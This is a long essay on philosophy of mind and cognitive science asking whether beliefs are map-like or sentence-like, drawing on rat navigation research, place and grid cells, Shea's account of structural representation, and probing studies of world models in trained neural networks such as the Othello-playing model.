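Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson's jigsaw puzzles seem to raise a problem for this. If a map has no smallest meaningful parts, rules that explain the meaning of each part by the meanings of its own parts will never reach a starting point. Blumson replies that the rules can start from medium-sized parts, such as a whole contour line. He admits that the rules then won't cover smaller parts of the map, which need another explanation.

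Another worry is that any division of a map into parts is arbitrary. Blumson points out that sentences have this problem too, because "John loves Mary" could be divided into "John" and "loves Mary" or into "John loves" and "Mary". He adopts a test from the philosopher Gareth Evans. A language with ten names and ten predicates has a hundred sentences, and we could describe its meanings with twenty rules or with a hundred. If speakers who forget one name stop understanding all ten sentences that contain it, the description with twenty rules is the right one. We can apply the same test to map readers, since somebody who forgets that the contour interval is 100 metres will stop knowing the heights of nearly all the rings at once.

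This convincingly answers the claim that maps have no compositional structure, and Camp agrees that they have one. But it does not show that the structure is as powerful as language's. The contour rule can be applied to its own result, but that result is always a height. A sentence can contain another complete sentence, as in "Sam believes that Cathy left", and the rings have nothing like this.

Kent Johnson argued in 2015 that the contrast between maps and sentences has little scientific use. He took several features that supposedly distinguish maps and showed how to add them to a simple logical language. For instance, we could add to Sam's list of coordinates a rule that anything of a listed kind is absent from every place not mentioned. The list would then have the absence condition without becoming a drawing. Johnson concluded that calling a system a map or a language gives researchers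 no useful information beyond its particular features. Camp doesn't claim the boundaries are sharp either, and wants to identify which differences matter.

Given Johnson's argument, we should ask whether beliefs update together, whether they can be negated and whether they can leave locations open, rather than whether they are maps or sentences. The labels "map" and "sentence" would be useful again only if features like these regularly occurred together.

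### Six marks of a language of thought

In "The Best Game in Town" (2023), Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum list six properties of a language of thought and argue that these cluster throughout cognitive science. A representation need not have all six, and they do not claim that the mind uses only this format. Sam's map also has several of the properties.

| Property | What it means | Does Sam's map have it? |
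|---|---|---|
| Discrete constituents | Separate parts carry separate elements of the content | Yes for landmarks, no for distances |
| Role-filler independence | A part stays the same whatever role it plays | Yes, within limits: the disc is the same wherever it goes |
| Predicate–argument structure | One part ascribes a property to what another part picks out | Disputed |
| Logical operators | Some parts mean "not", "or" or "if" | Only if Sam adds them |
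| Inferential promiscuity | The representation is available for many inferences | Depends on what can read it |
| Abstract content | It can represent a kind without showing how any instance looks | Yes |

Some of their evidence comes from vision. People who briefly see several coloured shapes at different angles may forget a shape's colour but remember its angle, or the reverse. This suggests that the representation of a shape has separate parts for colour and angle. Alon Hafri and colleagues asked people to watch a rapid series of photographs and respond to one target, such as a phone in a basket. People mistakenly responded to a knife in a cup more often than to pictures showing a different relation. The visual system therefore seems to represent containment separately from the objects involved.

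Benedek Kurdi and Yarrow Dunham studied attitudes that people reveal indirectly, for example through the speed of their responses. Participants read statements such as "if you see a blue square, Ibbonif is sincere" and then saw either a blue square or something else. Their attitudes varied with the conclusions they drew, including mistaken ones. If the attitudes came only from association, the name and the praise should have become linked in both cases. This evidence bears more directly on belief than the vision experiments do.

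Other evidence comes from creatures with little or no language. Shanti Mody and Susan Carey hid one sticker in cup A or B and another in cup C or D, then showed children that A was empty. Three-year-olds tended to choose B, the only certain option, but children of two and a half did not. In similar experiments, a grey parrot and some baboons also succeeded. The children and animals that succeeded may have reasoned "A or B; not A; therefore B", which would require something that means "or" and something that means "not".

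But a set of maps could support the same reasoning. Rescorla has proposed that navigating robots, and perhaps animals, assign probabilities to maps and adjust them as evidence comes in. For the cups there are four maps, with stickers in A and C, A and D, B and C, or B and D, each with a probability of ¼. Seeing that A is empty eliminates the first two and raises the others to ½. Both remaining maps have a sticker in B, so B is certain, while C and D stay at ½. No map needs a symbol for "or". Blumson's reply to Rescorla also applies here. The reasoning depends on the probabilities, and the animal could assign them to sentences just as easily, so the experiment is good evidence for a kind of reasoning but not for its format.

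David Chalmers raises a broader objection in a commentary on the paper. He distinguishes the claim that inner representations have a sentence-like structure from Fodor's stronger claim that thinking consists of operations on symbols. He opposes only the stronger claim, and he notes that Quilty-Dunn and colleagues do not defend it. But Fodor and Pylyshyn needed it for their argument against connectionist networks.

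There may also be more than one inner language. In *Problems and Mysteries of the Many Languages of Thought*, Mandelbaum, Dunham and colleagues (2022) suggest that such languages vary between species, stages of development and systems within one mind. That is plausible, but the more these languages vary, the less we learn from the label "language of thought" and the stronger Johnson's position becomes.

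### Whether format matters to belief

Even if many inner states are sentence-like, this may not be part of what makes someone a believer. Eric Schwitzgebel, who devised the example of the peak and the oasis, is a dispositionalist who thinks a person can fit the typical pattern of dispositions for a belief more or less closely. He describes Juliet, a professor who sincerely argues that all races are equally intelligent but whose spontaneous reactions to Black students suggest otherwise. He thinks she fits the pattern only in part, so there is no simple answer to whether she believes it.

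Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum replied in "Against Dispositionalism" (2018) that this merely describes what a theory of belief should explain. Like Fodor, they hold that belief is a relation to an inner representation. They add that psychologists discover what this relation is by studying how people acquire, store and change beliefs. Juliet could have two conflicting beliefs, stored separately, that affect her in different situations. This explanation, like other appeals to fragmentation, is hard to test unless we know in advance which belief will be active.

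Schwitzgebel returned to the dispute in a more recent chapter, "Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!". He argues against the view that an ordinary belief requires a stored representation with exactly that content, which is either present or absent, and that people act by retrieving particular representations. When Alice sets off for her office, for example, she might retrieve "he is at the office", "he is at work today" or "he is where I left him yesterday". A representationalist has to say that some of these are in her head and the others are not, whereas a dispositionalist treats them as overlapping descriptions of how she is disposed to behave.

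The representationalist can answer with an argument about explanation. In *Are There Different Kinds of Content?*, Heck considers labelling beliefs with ordinal numbers. Each belief could have its own number, but the numbers would hide how beliefs are connected. People who believe that *a* is F and that all Fs are G tend to believe that *a* is G when the question comes up. With numbered labels, this would be one arbitrary relation among countless others, whereas with structured contents the connection is easy to see. Heck argues that if we treat contents as structured for reasons like this, the structure should help to explain the pattern.

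This gives format a role in explaining how one belief leads to another. A dispositionalist can accept that and still hold, as Stalnaker did about Angus, that a person can have the same belief in either format. So experiments may be unable to settle the disagreement about what "belief" means. But Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also need separate vehicles for separate beliefs, and a believer with a single map would have inner representations without separate vehicles. The experiments on coloured shapes suggest that it would be evidence for separate vehicles if people regularly lost one long-term belief while keeping others that a map would store in the same marks.

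## Maps in animal brains and the test of use (1948 to today)

Psychologists were looking for inner maps in rats before philosophers argued about them in people. In "Cognitive Maps in Rats and Men" (1948), the American psychologist Edward Tolman reviewed experiments, many from his own laboratory, on what a rat learns in a maze. Tolman thought that the rat learns where things are, while many of his contemporaries thought that it learns a chain of responses, such as turning left at the first junction, and that reward strengthens each link.

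### Tolman's mazes

In 1930 Tolman and Charles Honzik ran three groups of hungry rats through a maze with 14 junctions. One group found food at the end every day, another never did, and the third found none until the eleventh day. For the first ten days, the third group made nearly as many wrong turns as the rats that never found food. The day after they first found it, they made about as few errors as the rats that had found it all along. They had evidently learned a good deal about the maze before they had any reason to show it, which psychologists call latent learning. This counts against the view that animals learn only what reward strengthens, but it doesn't show that the rats had a map. They could have learned, separately for each junction, which turn leads on and which is a dead end.

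A shortcut through unfamiliar ground seems to require more. Tolman, Benbow Ritchie and Donald Kalish reported the most famous test in 1946, which Duvelle and Grieves (2026) describe in detail in *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*. The experimenters trained 56 rats to cross a round table and follow a path with several right-angled turns to a box of food. A lamp behind the food was the only light in the room. They then blocked the path and added 18 straight ones that radiated from the table. One of these led almost exactly to where the food had been. Of the 53 rats that chose a path, 19 (36 per cent) took that one, compared with about 8 per cent expected by chance.

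The result entered the textbooks, but other researchers have mostly failed to repeat it. Duvelle and Grieves reviewed 47 experiments with rats, monkeys and people, including the original. Subjects took the shortcut more often than chance in only 17 per cent of the experiments, preferred paths next to the one they had trained on in 32 per cent, and had no preference in 26 per cent. Tolman's scoring may also have helped produce the original result. When a rat chose one of the six paths on the far left, which led away from the food, he counted its next choice instead.

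When later experimenters moved the lamp, rats did not follow it, which is evidence against critics' frequent suggestion that Tolman's rats simply headed for the lamp. A better alternative explanation is that a rat keeps a running total of its own movements. If it has gone 3 metres north and 4 metres east to reach food, the total gives the direction of the straight route and its length, 5 metres, without relating any other places to each other. But small errors in such a total should lead some rats to the paths on either side of the shortcut, and Tolman's rats took those less often than chance.

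Failing to take the shortcut is also weak evidence. *Failure to demonstrate short-cutting in a replication and extension* describes a virtual copy of the maze in which people walked between high walls. Some groups took the shortcut more than others, but Duvelle and Grieves note that all were equally good at pointing to the goal afterwards. People can know where something is and still not choose the path that leads there.

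Tolman may not have meant by "cognitive map" what later readers have taken him to mean. Delmore (2025) argues in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps* that treating the 1948 article as a turn away from behaviourism and towards inner representations badly distorts it.

### Place cells and grid cells

Brain recordings provide stronger evidence than the maze experiments. In 1971 John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky reported on 76 cells in the rat hippocampus, a brain structure important for memory. Eight of them fired mainly when the rat was in one part of the platform. O'Keefe called such cells place cells, and in 1978 he and Lynn Nadel argued in a book that the hippocampus contains a cognitive map. A researcher who records enough place cells can work out where the rat is from their firing. But cells that lie side by side in the hippocampus do not generally fire at neighbouring places, so their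 arrangement does not look like a plan of the room.

In 2005 Torkel Hafting, May-Britt and Edvard Moser and their colleagues described another kind of cell, the grid cell, in a region that sends signals to the hippocampus. Each grid cell fires at many places, which form a lattice of equilateral triangles across the floor. In their recordings, neighbouring points of the lattice were roughly 40 to 70 cm apart, and the pattern persisted in the dark. The regular spacing suggested that the brain has some way to measure distance, and so a map that represents distance accurately.

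Later findings weakened that suggestion. Julija Krupic and colleagues found in 2015 that the lattice is distorted when the rat is in a trapezium-shaped box. Because the lattice changes with the shape of the box, it cannot measure distance accurately.

People also seem to manage without a consistent map. William Warren and colleagues (2017) had volunteers walk through a virtual hedge maze with two "wormholes", which moved them to another part of the maze and rotated them by 90 degrees. The scenery changed so smoothly that the volunteers did not notice. No flat map could correctly show all the routes and distances in this maze, but the volunteers still learned their way around. When asked to walk straight to a hidden object, they set off in directions that did not fit together on any single map. The team concluded that people store a graph, in which places are joined by paths and each path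 has a rough length and direction.

A graph of this kind is still map-like in the sense used here, because if a path closes, removing one link changes every route that went through it. The experiment rules out, at least for these volunteers, a map that keeps all its distances and angles consistent. Rodents may use both kinds of representation, since *Hippocampal CA1 neuronal ensembles efficiently discriminate routes during foraging- and homing-like task* describes wild rodents as combining an abstract spatial map with a network of familiar routes.

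### Sequences that run ahead of the rat

Planning requires a rat to represent places where it is not, so a place cell that fires only when the rat is in the right place cannot help it plan. Pfeiffer and Foster (2013), in *Hippocampal place cell sequences depict future paths to remembered goals*, looked for place-cell activity that represents places elsewhere. They let four rats search for liquid chocolate in an arena 2 metres square with 36 wells. In each trial, the rat first had to find chocolate in an unpredictable well and could then get more from a "home" well, which stayed the same all day and moved the next day. For the first 19 trials of each day, the unpredictable well was a new one, so the rat had to find its way home from a new starting point.

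Electrodes recorded between 103 and 250 cells at once. When the rats paused, their place cells often fired in rapid sequences that traced a path across the arena. Pfeiffer and Foster found 2,028 of these sequences, which lasted about a tenth of a second on average and covered 40 to 199 cm. Sequences that began away from the home well ended there more often than at any other well. They also matched the path the rat was about to take much better than the path it had just taken, even in the first 19 trials, when the rat could not have been replaying an earlier run. When the rat was about to go somewhere other than the home well, the sequences matched that path and represented the home well less. So the same stored layout produced different sequences depending on where the rat was going, much as a person with one set of beliefs acts differently when their desires change.

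Place cells can also trace paths a rat has never walked. In *Hippocampal place cells construct reward related sequences through unexplored space*, rats saw food on one of two arms of a track before they could enter either. While they rested, their place cells fired in sequences that matched those from later runs along the arm with the food.

This evidence is still correlational, and a sequence could predict a choice without contributing to it. Earlier experimenters had used electric current to interrupt the bursts of activity in which these sequences occur. According to Pfeiffer and Foster, doing this to waking rats impaired their working memory but not their memory for fixed features of the task. This shows that the bursts matter to behaviour, but not that rats use them to choose a route.

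Other recordings count against the idea that the sequences are plans. *The hippocampus as a generative model* discusses a study that found no link between the sequences and the rat's next choice. The sequences represented places where the rat had found reward before or had not been recently. The review suggests that they may protect old memories and prepare the animal for later decisions. Findings also differ on the sequences that occur while a rat is running. Wikenheiser and Redish (2015), in *Hippocampal theta sequences reflect current goals*, found that these reflect where the animal is heading, but *Spatial Learning Drives Rapid Goal Representation in Hippocampal Ripples* reports that newly learned goals appeared in the sequences during pauses and not in those during running.

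Animals may not always need the hippocampus for this. *Execution of new trajectories toward a stable goal without a functional hippocampus* reports that they can take new routes to a familiar goal without it. The evidence that rats have map-like states is therefore much stronger than the evidence about when they use them to navigate. In continuing research on the second question, Shearer, Rawson and colleagues (2025) argue in *Memory reactivation during rest forms shortcuts in a cognitive map* that reactivating memories during rest creates new links in the map.

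### The job description challenge

Scientists often call a brain cell a representation. In *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), William Ramsey, who had earlier argued together with Stich and Garon that some networks contain no beliefs, asked what this label adds. A gun's firing pin moves when somebody pulls the trigger, and its movement sets off the cartridge. The movement carries reliable information about the trigger, but we can explain how the gun works without saying that the pin represents the trigger. Ramsey's "job description challenge" is to say what an inner state does that makes it a representation rather than just a causal link like the firing pin.

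Ramsey thought that states which merely detect something fail the challenge. By his standard, the state that made Dretske's trained rat press its lever is a relay, like the firing pin. An inner map passes because a system that works out a route on it is using the map in place of the terrain.

Rupert (2018), in *Representation and mental representation*, proposes that a detector is a mental representation if it belongs to a system that produces intelligent behaviour, helps to guide behaviour towards the thing it detects, and came to do so through a distinctively cognitive process such as learning. The firing pin meets none of these conditions. But Ramsey could answer that the conditions only distinguish relays in minds from other relays. They don't establish whether the state in Dretske's rat does anything that a relay could not do. Rupert also deliberately leaves open whether detectors are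 representations in any more general sense.

### Shea's test

The British philosopher Nicholas Shea set out a more exact account of maps. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, starts with a definition of structural correspondence. Let *V* be a relation among vehicles, *H* a relation among things in the world, and *f* a rule that pairs each vehicle with a thing. There is a structural correspondence if, for any two vehicles *v*₁ and *v*₂:

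*V*(*v*₁, *v*₂) holds exactly when *H*(*f*(*v*₁), *f*(*v*₂)) holds.

On a road map, for instance, two dots are within 5 cm of each other exactly when the towns they mark are within 5 km of each other.

This condition is far too easy to meet. Shea points out that the pebbles on Horse Guards Parade in London corresponded to the towns and rivers of India before the British surveyed the country. The correspondence requires only that each pebble be paired with a town and that two pebbles count as "related" whenever their towns are close together. The Survey of India was still worth making because people can see how far apart two marks on paper are, and the corresponding distances on the ground mattered to the colonial government.

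Shea therefore adds three requirements:

- The system must respond in a systematic way to the relation among its vehicles.
- The relation in the world must matter to something the system has the function of doing. For Shea, this means an outcome that it reaches reliably in varied circumstances, and that evolution, learning or the animal's own survival has helped to keep in place.
- The correspondence must help to explain how the system achieves this outcome.

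If a correspondence meets all three, the system exploits it, and the relation among the vehicles represents the relation in the world.

Each of a rat's place cells, for example, carries information about where the rat is. The rat could learn to pull a lever whenever the cell for the top right corner fires. It would then be using that cell as a detector, without using any relations between cells. But as a rat explores, the cells for nearby places come to activate each other. Shea calls this relation co-activation, and it corresponds to nearness in the arena.

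Suppose the rat is at A and has found food at T. It can go to T through B or take a longer route through C and D. While it pauses, cell *a* activates *b* and *c*. Cell *b* activates *t*, and *c* activates *d*, which activates *t*. The chain *a–b–t* has two steps and *a–c–d–t* has three, so a rat that follows the shorter chain takes the shorter route. If someone rewired the cells so that *c* activated *t* and *b* activated *d*, each cell would still fire in its own place, but the shortest chain would be *a–c–t* and the rat would set off on the longer route. Its success therefore depends on the relations between the cells, not only on what each cell detects.

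Shea presents the choice of the shortest chain as a simplification. The recordings that found no link between sequences and the rat's next choice are a problem for that simplification, but less so for his general claim. Even if the sequences only prepare the rat for later decisions, they can do so because co-activation corresponds to nearness, and that correspondence would still help explain how the rat gets to the food.

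He also sets beliefs and desires aside and applies his account to simpler processes that the whole animal need not be aware of. So even if rats exploit the map in the hippocampus, their beliefs, and ours, may be stored differently. But if rats do exploit it, then an inner state can guide action by being map-like, a possibility that Frank Ramsey's remark about steering left open.

### Correspondences that nobody uses

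Vervet monkeys have different alarm calls for eagles, leopards and snakes. Eagles are usually higher off the ground than leopards, and leopards higher than snakes, so we can define a relation among the calls that corresponds to "higher than". But a monkey that hears the eagle call reacts to it without comparing it with the other calls. Because the monkeys don't use this relation, it doesn't represent anything.

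The honeybee's dance is a harder case, because its correspondence is not contrived. A bee that has found nectar dances at an angle that indicates the nectar's direction, and similar angles indicate similar directions. This organisation makes small errors less harmful. But according to Shea, a bee that follows a dance flies in the direction it indicates without comparing it with other dances, so the bees do not use the relations between dances. The same question arises about the brain's early visual areas, whose retina-like layout was central to the dispute over mental imagery. Researchers disagree about whether later processing uses that layout.

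### Whether maps differ from detectors

In 2021, Gregory Nirshberg and Lawrence Shapiro argued that maps and detectors differ only in degree. A thermometer is a standard example of a detector, but its mercury rises with the temperature, so its states correspond to temperatures as points on a map correspond to places. In "Structural Representations Do Not Meet the Job Description Challenge", published the same year, Marco Facchin drew a more radical conclusion. If detectors also have the features that are supposed to make maps representations, and detectors are only relays, then those features cannot make something a representation.

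Shea's treatment of the bees suggests that a thermostat does not use the correspondence between heights and temperatures, because it turns on the heating at 17 degrees without comparing the present height of its column with any other height. He makes a similar point with a toy car invented by the philosopher Robert Cummins. A pin running along a slit in a card steers the car, and the slit bends where the track bends. The car starts at a known point and its wheels move the pin forward as it advances, so the steering depends on distances along the slit matching distances along the track. If the car instead detected its position at every moment and set the pin accordingly, it would no longer use that match, even though the card could look the same.

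This is a real difference in how the two cars work, though it may be a small one. A thermostat that compared the present reading with the last one, to see how fast a room was cooling, would exploit a relation between its states, but few people would say that it had a map. So Nirshberg and Shapiro seem right that there are intermediate cases. Facchin's argument is a bigger problem for Ramsey, who accepted maps and rejected detectors, than for Shea, who thinks that a system can also represent things by exploiting a mere correlation. But Shea then needs an independent reason to count exploited correlations as representations. His reason is that they help explain why an animal tends to succeed when its inner state is correct and fail when it is wrong.

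### Content as a gloss

The American philosopher Frances Egan agrees that correspondences are easy to find but doubts that a further natural relation is needed to fix what a state represents. *How to Think about Mental Content* discusses a theory of how people reach for things. The brain works out where the hand and the target are, and subtracts one position from the other. If the target is at (30, 40) and the hand at (10, 25), in centimetres, the hand has to move by (20, 15). A sailor who knows the way from his home port to his ship, and from the port to a buried treasure, can use the same subtraction to find his course. For Egan, the theory proper is the mathematical description, which would still be true of the mechanism in different surroundings. When scientists add that one quantity represents the hand and another the target, they are giving a gloss, which connects the mathematics to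 the ability they set out to explain. Which gloss is best depends partly on what they want to know.

For the rat, the theory proper would describe a network that finds the shortest chain between two points. The gloss would be that the points stand for places and the chain stands for a route to food.

Shea (2013), in *Naturalising Representational Content*, had defended the opposite view, that content is a real property which a system has partly because of its surroundings. The rat's cells fire in particular places, and its past success in finding food helped to shape the connections between those cells. These facts do not depend on anybody's interests. Egan can accept them and still ask which of them determines the content. Co-activation might represent that two places are close together, or that the rat can get from one to the other quickly, and in an open arena both are true of the same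 pairs of places.

Experiments can sometimes show whether co-activation of place cells represents how close two places are or how the rat can get between them. Two places on either side of a wall are close together, but the run between them is long. In 2022 John Widloski and David Foster reported that place-cell sequences went around barriers, even when the barriers had recently moved. This favours the view that co-activation represents how the rat can get about, and the reason for preferring that view does not depend on what the researchers wanted to know. But if two candidates have always coincided in the life of the rat and its ancestors, it is hard to see what besides the researchers' interests could decide between them.

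## Map-like states in trained networks (2018–2026)

Experimenters studying the map in a rat's brain can record only some of the brain's cells at once, and they can never repeat a trial exactly. In an artificial neural network, researchers can record every unit, change any of them and rerun the same situation as often as they like. This makes it much easier to find out whether a network has something like a map and whether the map affects what the network does.

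### Probes and edits

Modern networks are like Network A, which judged whether dogs have fur, but much larger. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations. A probe is a simple classifier or regression that researchers train to predict some quantity from these numbers. To look for a map in a navigating agent, they might record its activations at thousands of known positions, train a probe to predict position from most of these recordings, and test how well it does on the rest.

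A probe can accurately read information that the network doesn't use. Suppose one unit tracks how far north an agent is and another tracks how far east, but every connection out of the "east" unit has a strength of zero. A probe could read both quantities perfectly, although the "east" unit has no effect on where the agent goes. A powerful probe may also calculate something that the network doesn't. If the activations preserve a record of every turn the agent has made, the probe could learn to calculate the agent's position from that record even if the network never does. Researchers can check for this by training the same kind of probe on a network with random connections.

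To test whether the network uses the information a probe finds, researchers change the activations so that the probe gives a different reading, let the rest of the network run as usual, and check whether the output changes as it should. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) adds that an edit must change the targeted information without disturbing the rest, and that researchers should compare it with random edits and edits aimed at the wrong target. If the network predicts many steps ahead by itself, the edit should also produce the whole sequence that follows from the new starting point. Such edits can show that an inner state affects behaviour, but to meet Shea's test for maps, they would also have to show that the relations between states matter.

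### Agents that find their way

In 2018 Andrea Banino and colleagues, mostly at the AI company DeepMind, trained a network to track a simulated rat's position from its speed and turning. Some of its units became active in a triangular lattice of places, much like grid cells. The team then built the network into an agent that learned to find goals in virtual mazes and took shortcuts when they opened up. Silencing the most grid-like units harmed the agent's performance more than silencing other units chosen at random.

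The result suggested that any system that has to track its own position will develop a grid. Rylan Schaeffer, Mikail Khona and Ila Fiete challenged this in 2022. They trained thousands of networks and found that most learned to track position but few developed grid-like units. These networks typically learn by predicting the activity of simulated place cells, and lattices appeared only when the designers gave those cells particular response patterns. Schaeffer and his colleagues concluded that the designers had, in effect, built the grids in. Ben Sorscher and colleagues replied that the choice of response patterns is not arbitrary, because their theory predicts which ones produce grids. This dispute matters a great deal for explaining why brains have grid cells, but less for whether Banino's agent used its lattice, because the silencing experiment is evidence that it did, wherever the lattice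 came from.

Erik Wijmans and colleagues (2023) studied blind agents that moved through simulated houses, sensing only their own movement and the location of the goal. The agents still reached the goal about 95 per cent of the time in houses that were new to them. When the researchers gave a second agent the memory that the first had built up on its trip, the second agent found shorter routes between the same two points. The researchers could also decode a rough floor plan from the memory, although nobody had designed it to hold one. The plan tended to leave out detours, so what the agents remembered depended on the task.

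The second agent's shortcuts show that the memory contained more about the house than a list of the first agent's moves. But the researchers trained the second agent to use that memory, so its success is weaker evidence about how the first agent used the memory.

### A board the network never saw

The best-known inner map in a network represents the board game Othello, in which two players place black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a language model on lists of moves such as "E6", with nothing to indicate that the game has a board or that C4 is next to B4. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, the model's top prediction for the next move was illegal only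 0.01 per cent of the time.

The network could not simply have memorised the games. When Li and colleagues picked one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training set, the error rate was still only 0.02 per cent. They then trained two kinds of probe to tell whether each tile was black, white or empty. A linear probe can only multiply each activation by a fixed weight and add up the results, while a nonlinear probe is itself a small network. The table shows the percentage of tiles each kind got wrong at its best layer.

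| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Random connections | 26.7 | 25.4 |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6 | 9.4 |
| Trained on random legal games | 20.4 | 1.7 |

The nonlinear probe did badly on the untrained network, so the probe was not working out the board by itself. To test whether the trained network used the board information, Li and colleagues picked a tile and adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe's output for that tile changed to the opposite colour. They repeated this in successive layers, because later layers would otherwise restore the old board from unedited information. The network's predictions then largely matched the legal moves on the edited board. The average number of errors fell from more than 2.5 per board to about 0.1. The method worked even for boards that no legal game could produce.

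Li and colleagues concluded from the linear probe's failure that any representation of the board did not have a simple linear form. But *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) reported that a linear probe can read the board well if it classifies pieces as "mine" or "yours", relative to the player about to move, instead of black or white.

A small example shows why the difference matters. Let *u* be +1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let *t* be +1 on Black's turn and −1 on White's. The disc is black when *u* and *t* are equal. A linear probe calculates *au* + *bt* + *c*, and we need the result to be positive for black discs and negative for white ones:

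- For the two black cases, (+1, +1) and (−1, −1), the results add up to 2*c*, so *c* must be positive.
- For the two white cases, (+1, −1) and (−1, +1), they also add up to 2*c*, so *c* must be negative.

So no linear probe can read the colour from these two numbers, even though together they determine it completely. A probe's failure shows only that the information is not there in a form the probe can read. Once the 2023 researchers had found the right form, they could also edit the board by adding or subtracting a fixed pattern of activations.

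Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the test with seven language models. They recovered the board layout with up to 99 per cent accuracy using an unsupervised method, and found that the models had learned similar features.

Ramsey, Stich and Garon conceded that a hidden code would seriously undermine their argument about Network A, and the Othello network has something like one. Its information about the tile E6 is spread over many units, yet researchers can change it without changing the information about other tiles, and the network's behaviour changes in the right way. But the network's representation of the board lasts for only one game, while the argument about Network A concerned long-term memories, which a network stores in its connections.

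The experiments show less about format, because the probes and edits deal with one tile at a time. A list with entries such as "E6: mine" would give the same results, as long as later layers could compute the legal moves from it.

### Good directions from an impossible city

A network can predict well without a coherent map. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, illustrate this with a game in which two players drop discs into seven columns, each holding up to 1,000 discs, until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random has no information about the board, but its moves are legal in more than 99 per cent of positions because columns are rarely full.

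They therefore proposed two tests that look further ahead:

- Compression: if two sequences of moves lead to the same position, the network should allow the same continuations after both.
- Distinction: if two sequences lead to different positions, the network should allow the continuations that are legal in one and not in the other.

For example, column 1 might have room for two more discs on one board and three on another. Both boards allow a disc in column 1, so testing only the next move cannot distinguish them. Only the second board allows three more discs in that column. The random program passes the compression test because it allows every move on every board, but it fails the distinction test because it allows three more discs in column 1 on both boards.

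Vafa and colleagues applied the tests to networks trained on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan, which has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets in their data. Nearly 100 per cent of the turns the networks predicted were possible, and they usually found the shortest route between two intersections. Their activations also seemed to encode the taxi's location. But when the researchers reconstructed the street map implied by the networks' predictions, it contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers that crossed other streets. The networks' route planning also broke down when the researchers forced them to take detours. The researchers found similar incoherence in networks trained on Othello and logic puzzles.

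Impossible streets alone do not show that a network has no map-like states, since people can also get around without a consistent map, as Warren's volunteers did in the maze with wormholes. The detours are stronger evidence. A single map shows each intersection once, so what it shows about the streets leading out applies whichever way the driver arrived. A network that can find the way from an intersection only after certain routes is more like Lewis, with his separate fragments of belief about Nassau Street. It may have many partial maps, or only a large stock of routes. Either way, an accurate probe for the taxi's position would have suggested a much better map than the one the network uses.

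### What it means to contain a world model

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, asked how well an agent must perform before it must have learned how its surroundings work. They define a world model as the approximate probabilities of each possible next state, given every state of the world and every action. A representation of the present state alone, such as one of the Othello board, does not count.

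Their theorem makes three main assumptions:

- The world has finitely many states and fixed probabilities. The agent can see which state it is in, has at least two actions, and can get from any state to any other.
- Somebody can give the agent goals made up of as many as *n* steps in a set order, including goals of the form "do this sequence or that one". The agent chooses its actions without randomising.
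- For every goal of this kind, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best chance any agent could have. If δ is 0.1, it does at least 90 per cent as well as possible.

They assume nothing about what is inside the agent or how it learned. Unlike Savage, they do not require it to rank all its options consistently.

The proof describes how to extract the model by giving the agent goals and watching what it does. Suppose a lever opens a hatch 30 per cent of the time, and we want to find this figure from the agent's choices alone. We tell the agent to pull the lever ten times and achieve one of two results, either the hatch opening at most *r* times or the hatch opening more than *r* times. We make the two options begin with different actions, so the agent's first move shows which one it has chosen.

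| *r* | Chance of "at most *r*" | Chance of "more than *r*" | What an ideal agent goes for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38% | 62% | More than 2 |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | At most 3 |

An ideal agent switches between *r* = 2 and *r* = 3. This would happen only if the lever's probability lay between about 0.26 and 0.36. With more pulls the range becomes narrower, and we can repeat the procedure for every state, action and result. An imperfect agent may switch a little too early or too late, which makes the estimate less precise. If P is the true probability, the error is at most

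√[2P(1 − P) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))].

For P = 0.3, δ = 0.1 and goals of 101 steps, this is about 0.07. Halving the error requires goals with about four times as many steps.

Frank Ramsey's method also finds a number from the point at which an agent changes its choice, but that number measures how confident the agent was, whether or not its confidence matched the facts. Richens and colleagues assume that the agent succeeds, so they can recover facts about the world from its choices. They contrast their approach with representation theorems, which may assign beliefs and desires even to an agent that acts at random.

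The theorem does not apply to agents that pursue only immediate results. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to open the hatch at once, but not how likely that action is to work. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody could recover the probabilities from its choices, even if it always chose correctly. They tested a version of their procedure on agents trained in an artificial world with 20 states and five actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions, but the recovered model was accurate on average. It improved as the agents learned to handle longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that cannot see everything or that choose partly at random.

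An agent can contain a world model in this sense without representing it explicitly. For example, an agent could consist of a gigantic table listing the right action for every goal and situation, like the conversation machine that Ned Block imagined. It would meet the conditions of the theorem, so it would contain a world model, but no entry would give the hatch's probability as 0.3. We would have to derive that figure by comparing many entries, much as a chess program can derive from a list of moves that its queen has not moved. Richens and colleagues accept that they have proved only that the model exists in the agent's pattern of choices, not that the agent uses it to plan.

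They claim that a capable agent's activations must encode a world model, because its actions depend on them. This seems too strong for the activations at any one moment. An agent with a single goal only has to decide what to do next, and the model emerges from what the agent would do given many other goals, which makes the model a fact about the agent's dispositions. The model's format also remains open, since a set of probabilities could take the form of sentences, a graph or a pattern of connections.

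Richens and colleagues also criticise the use of edits to prove that a network has a world model. They argue that requiring the agent to adapt correctly when we edit its map practically assumes a causal model from the start. This objection would hold if experimenters took the adaptation for granted, but Li and colleagues measured whether the network adapted, and it could have failed to do so.

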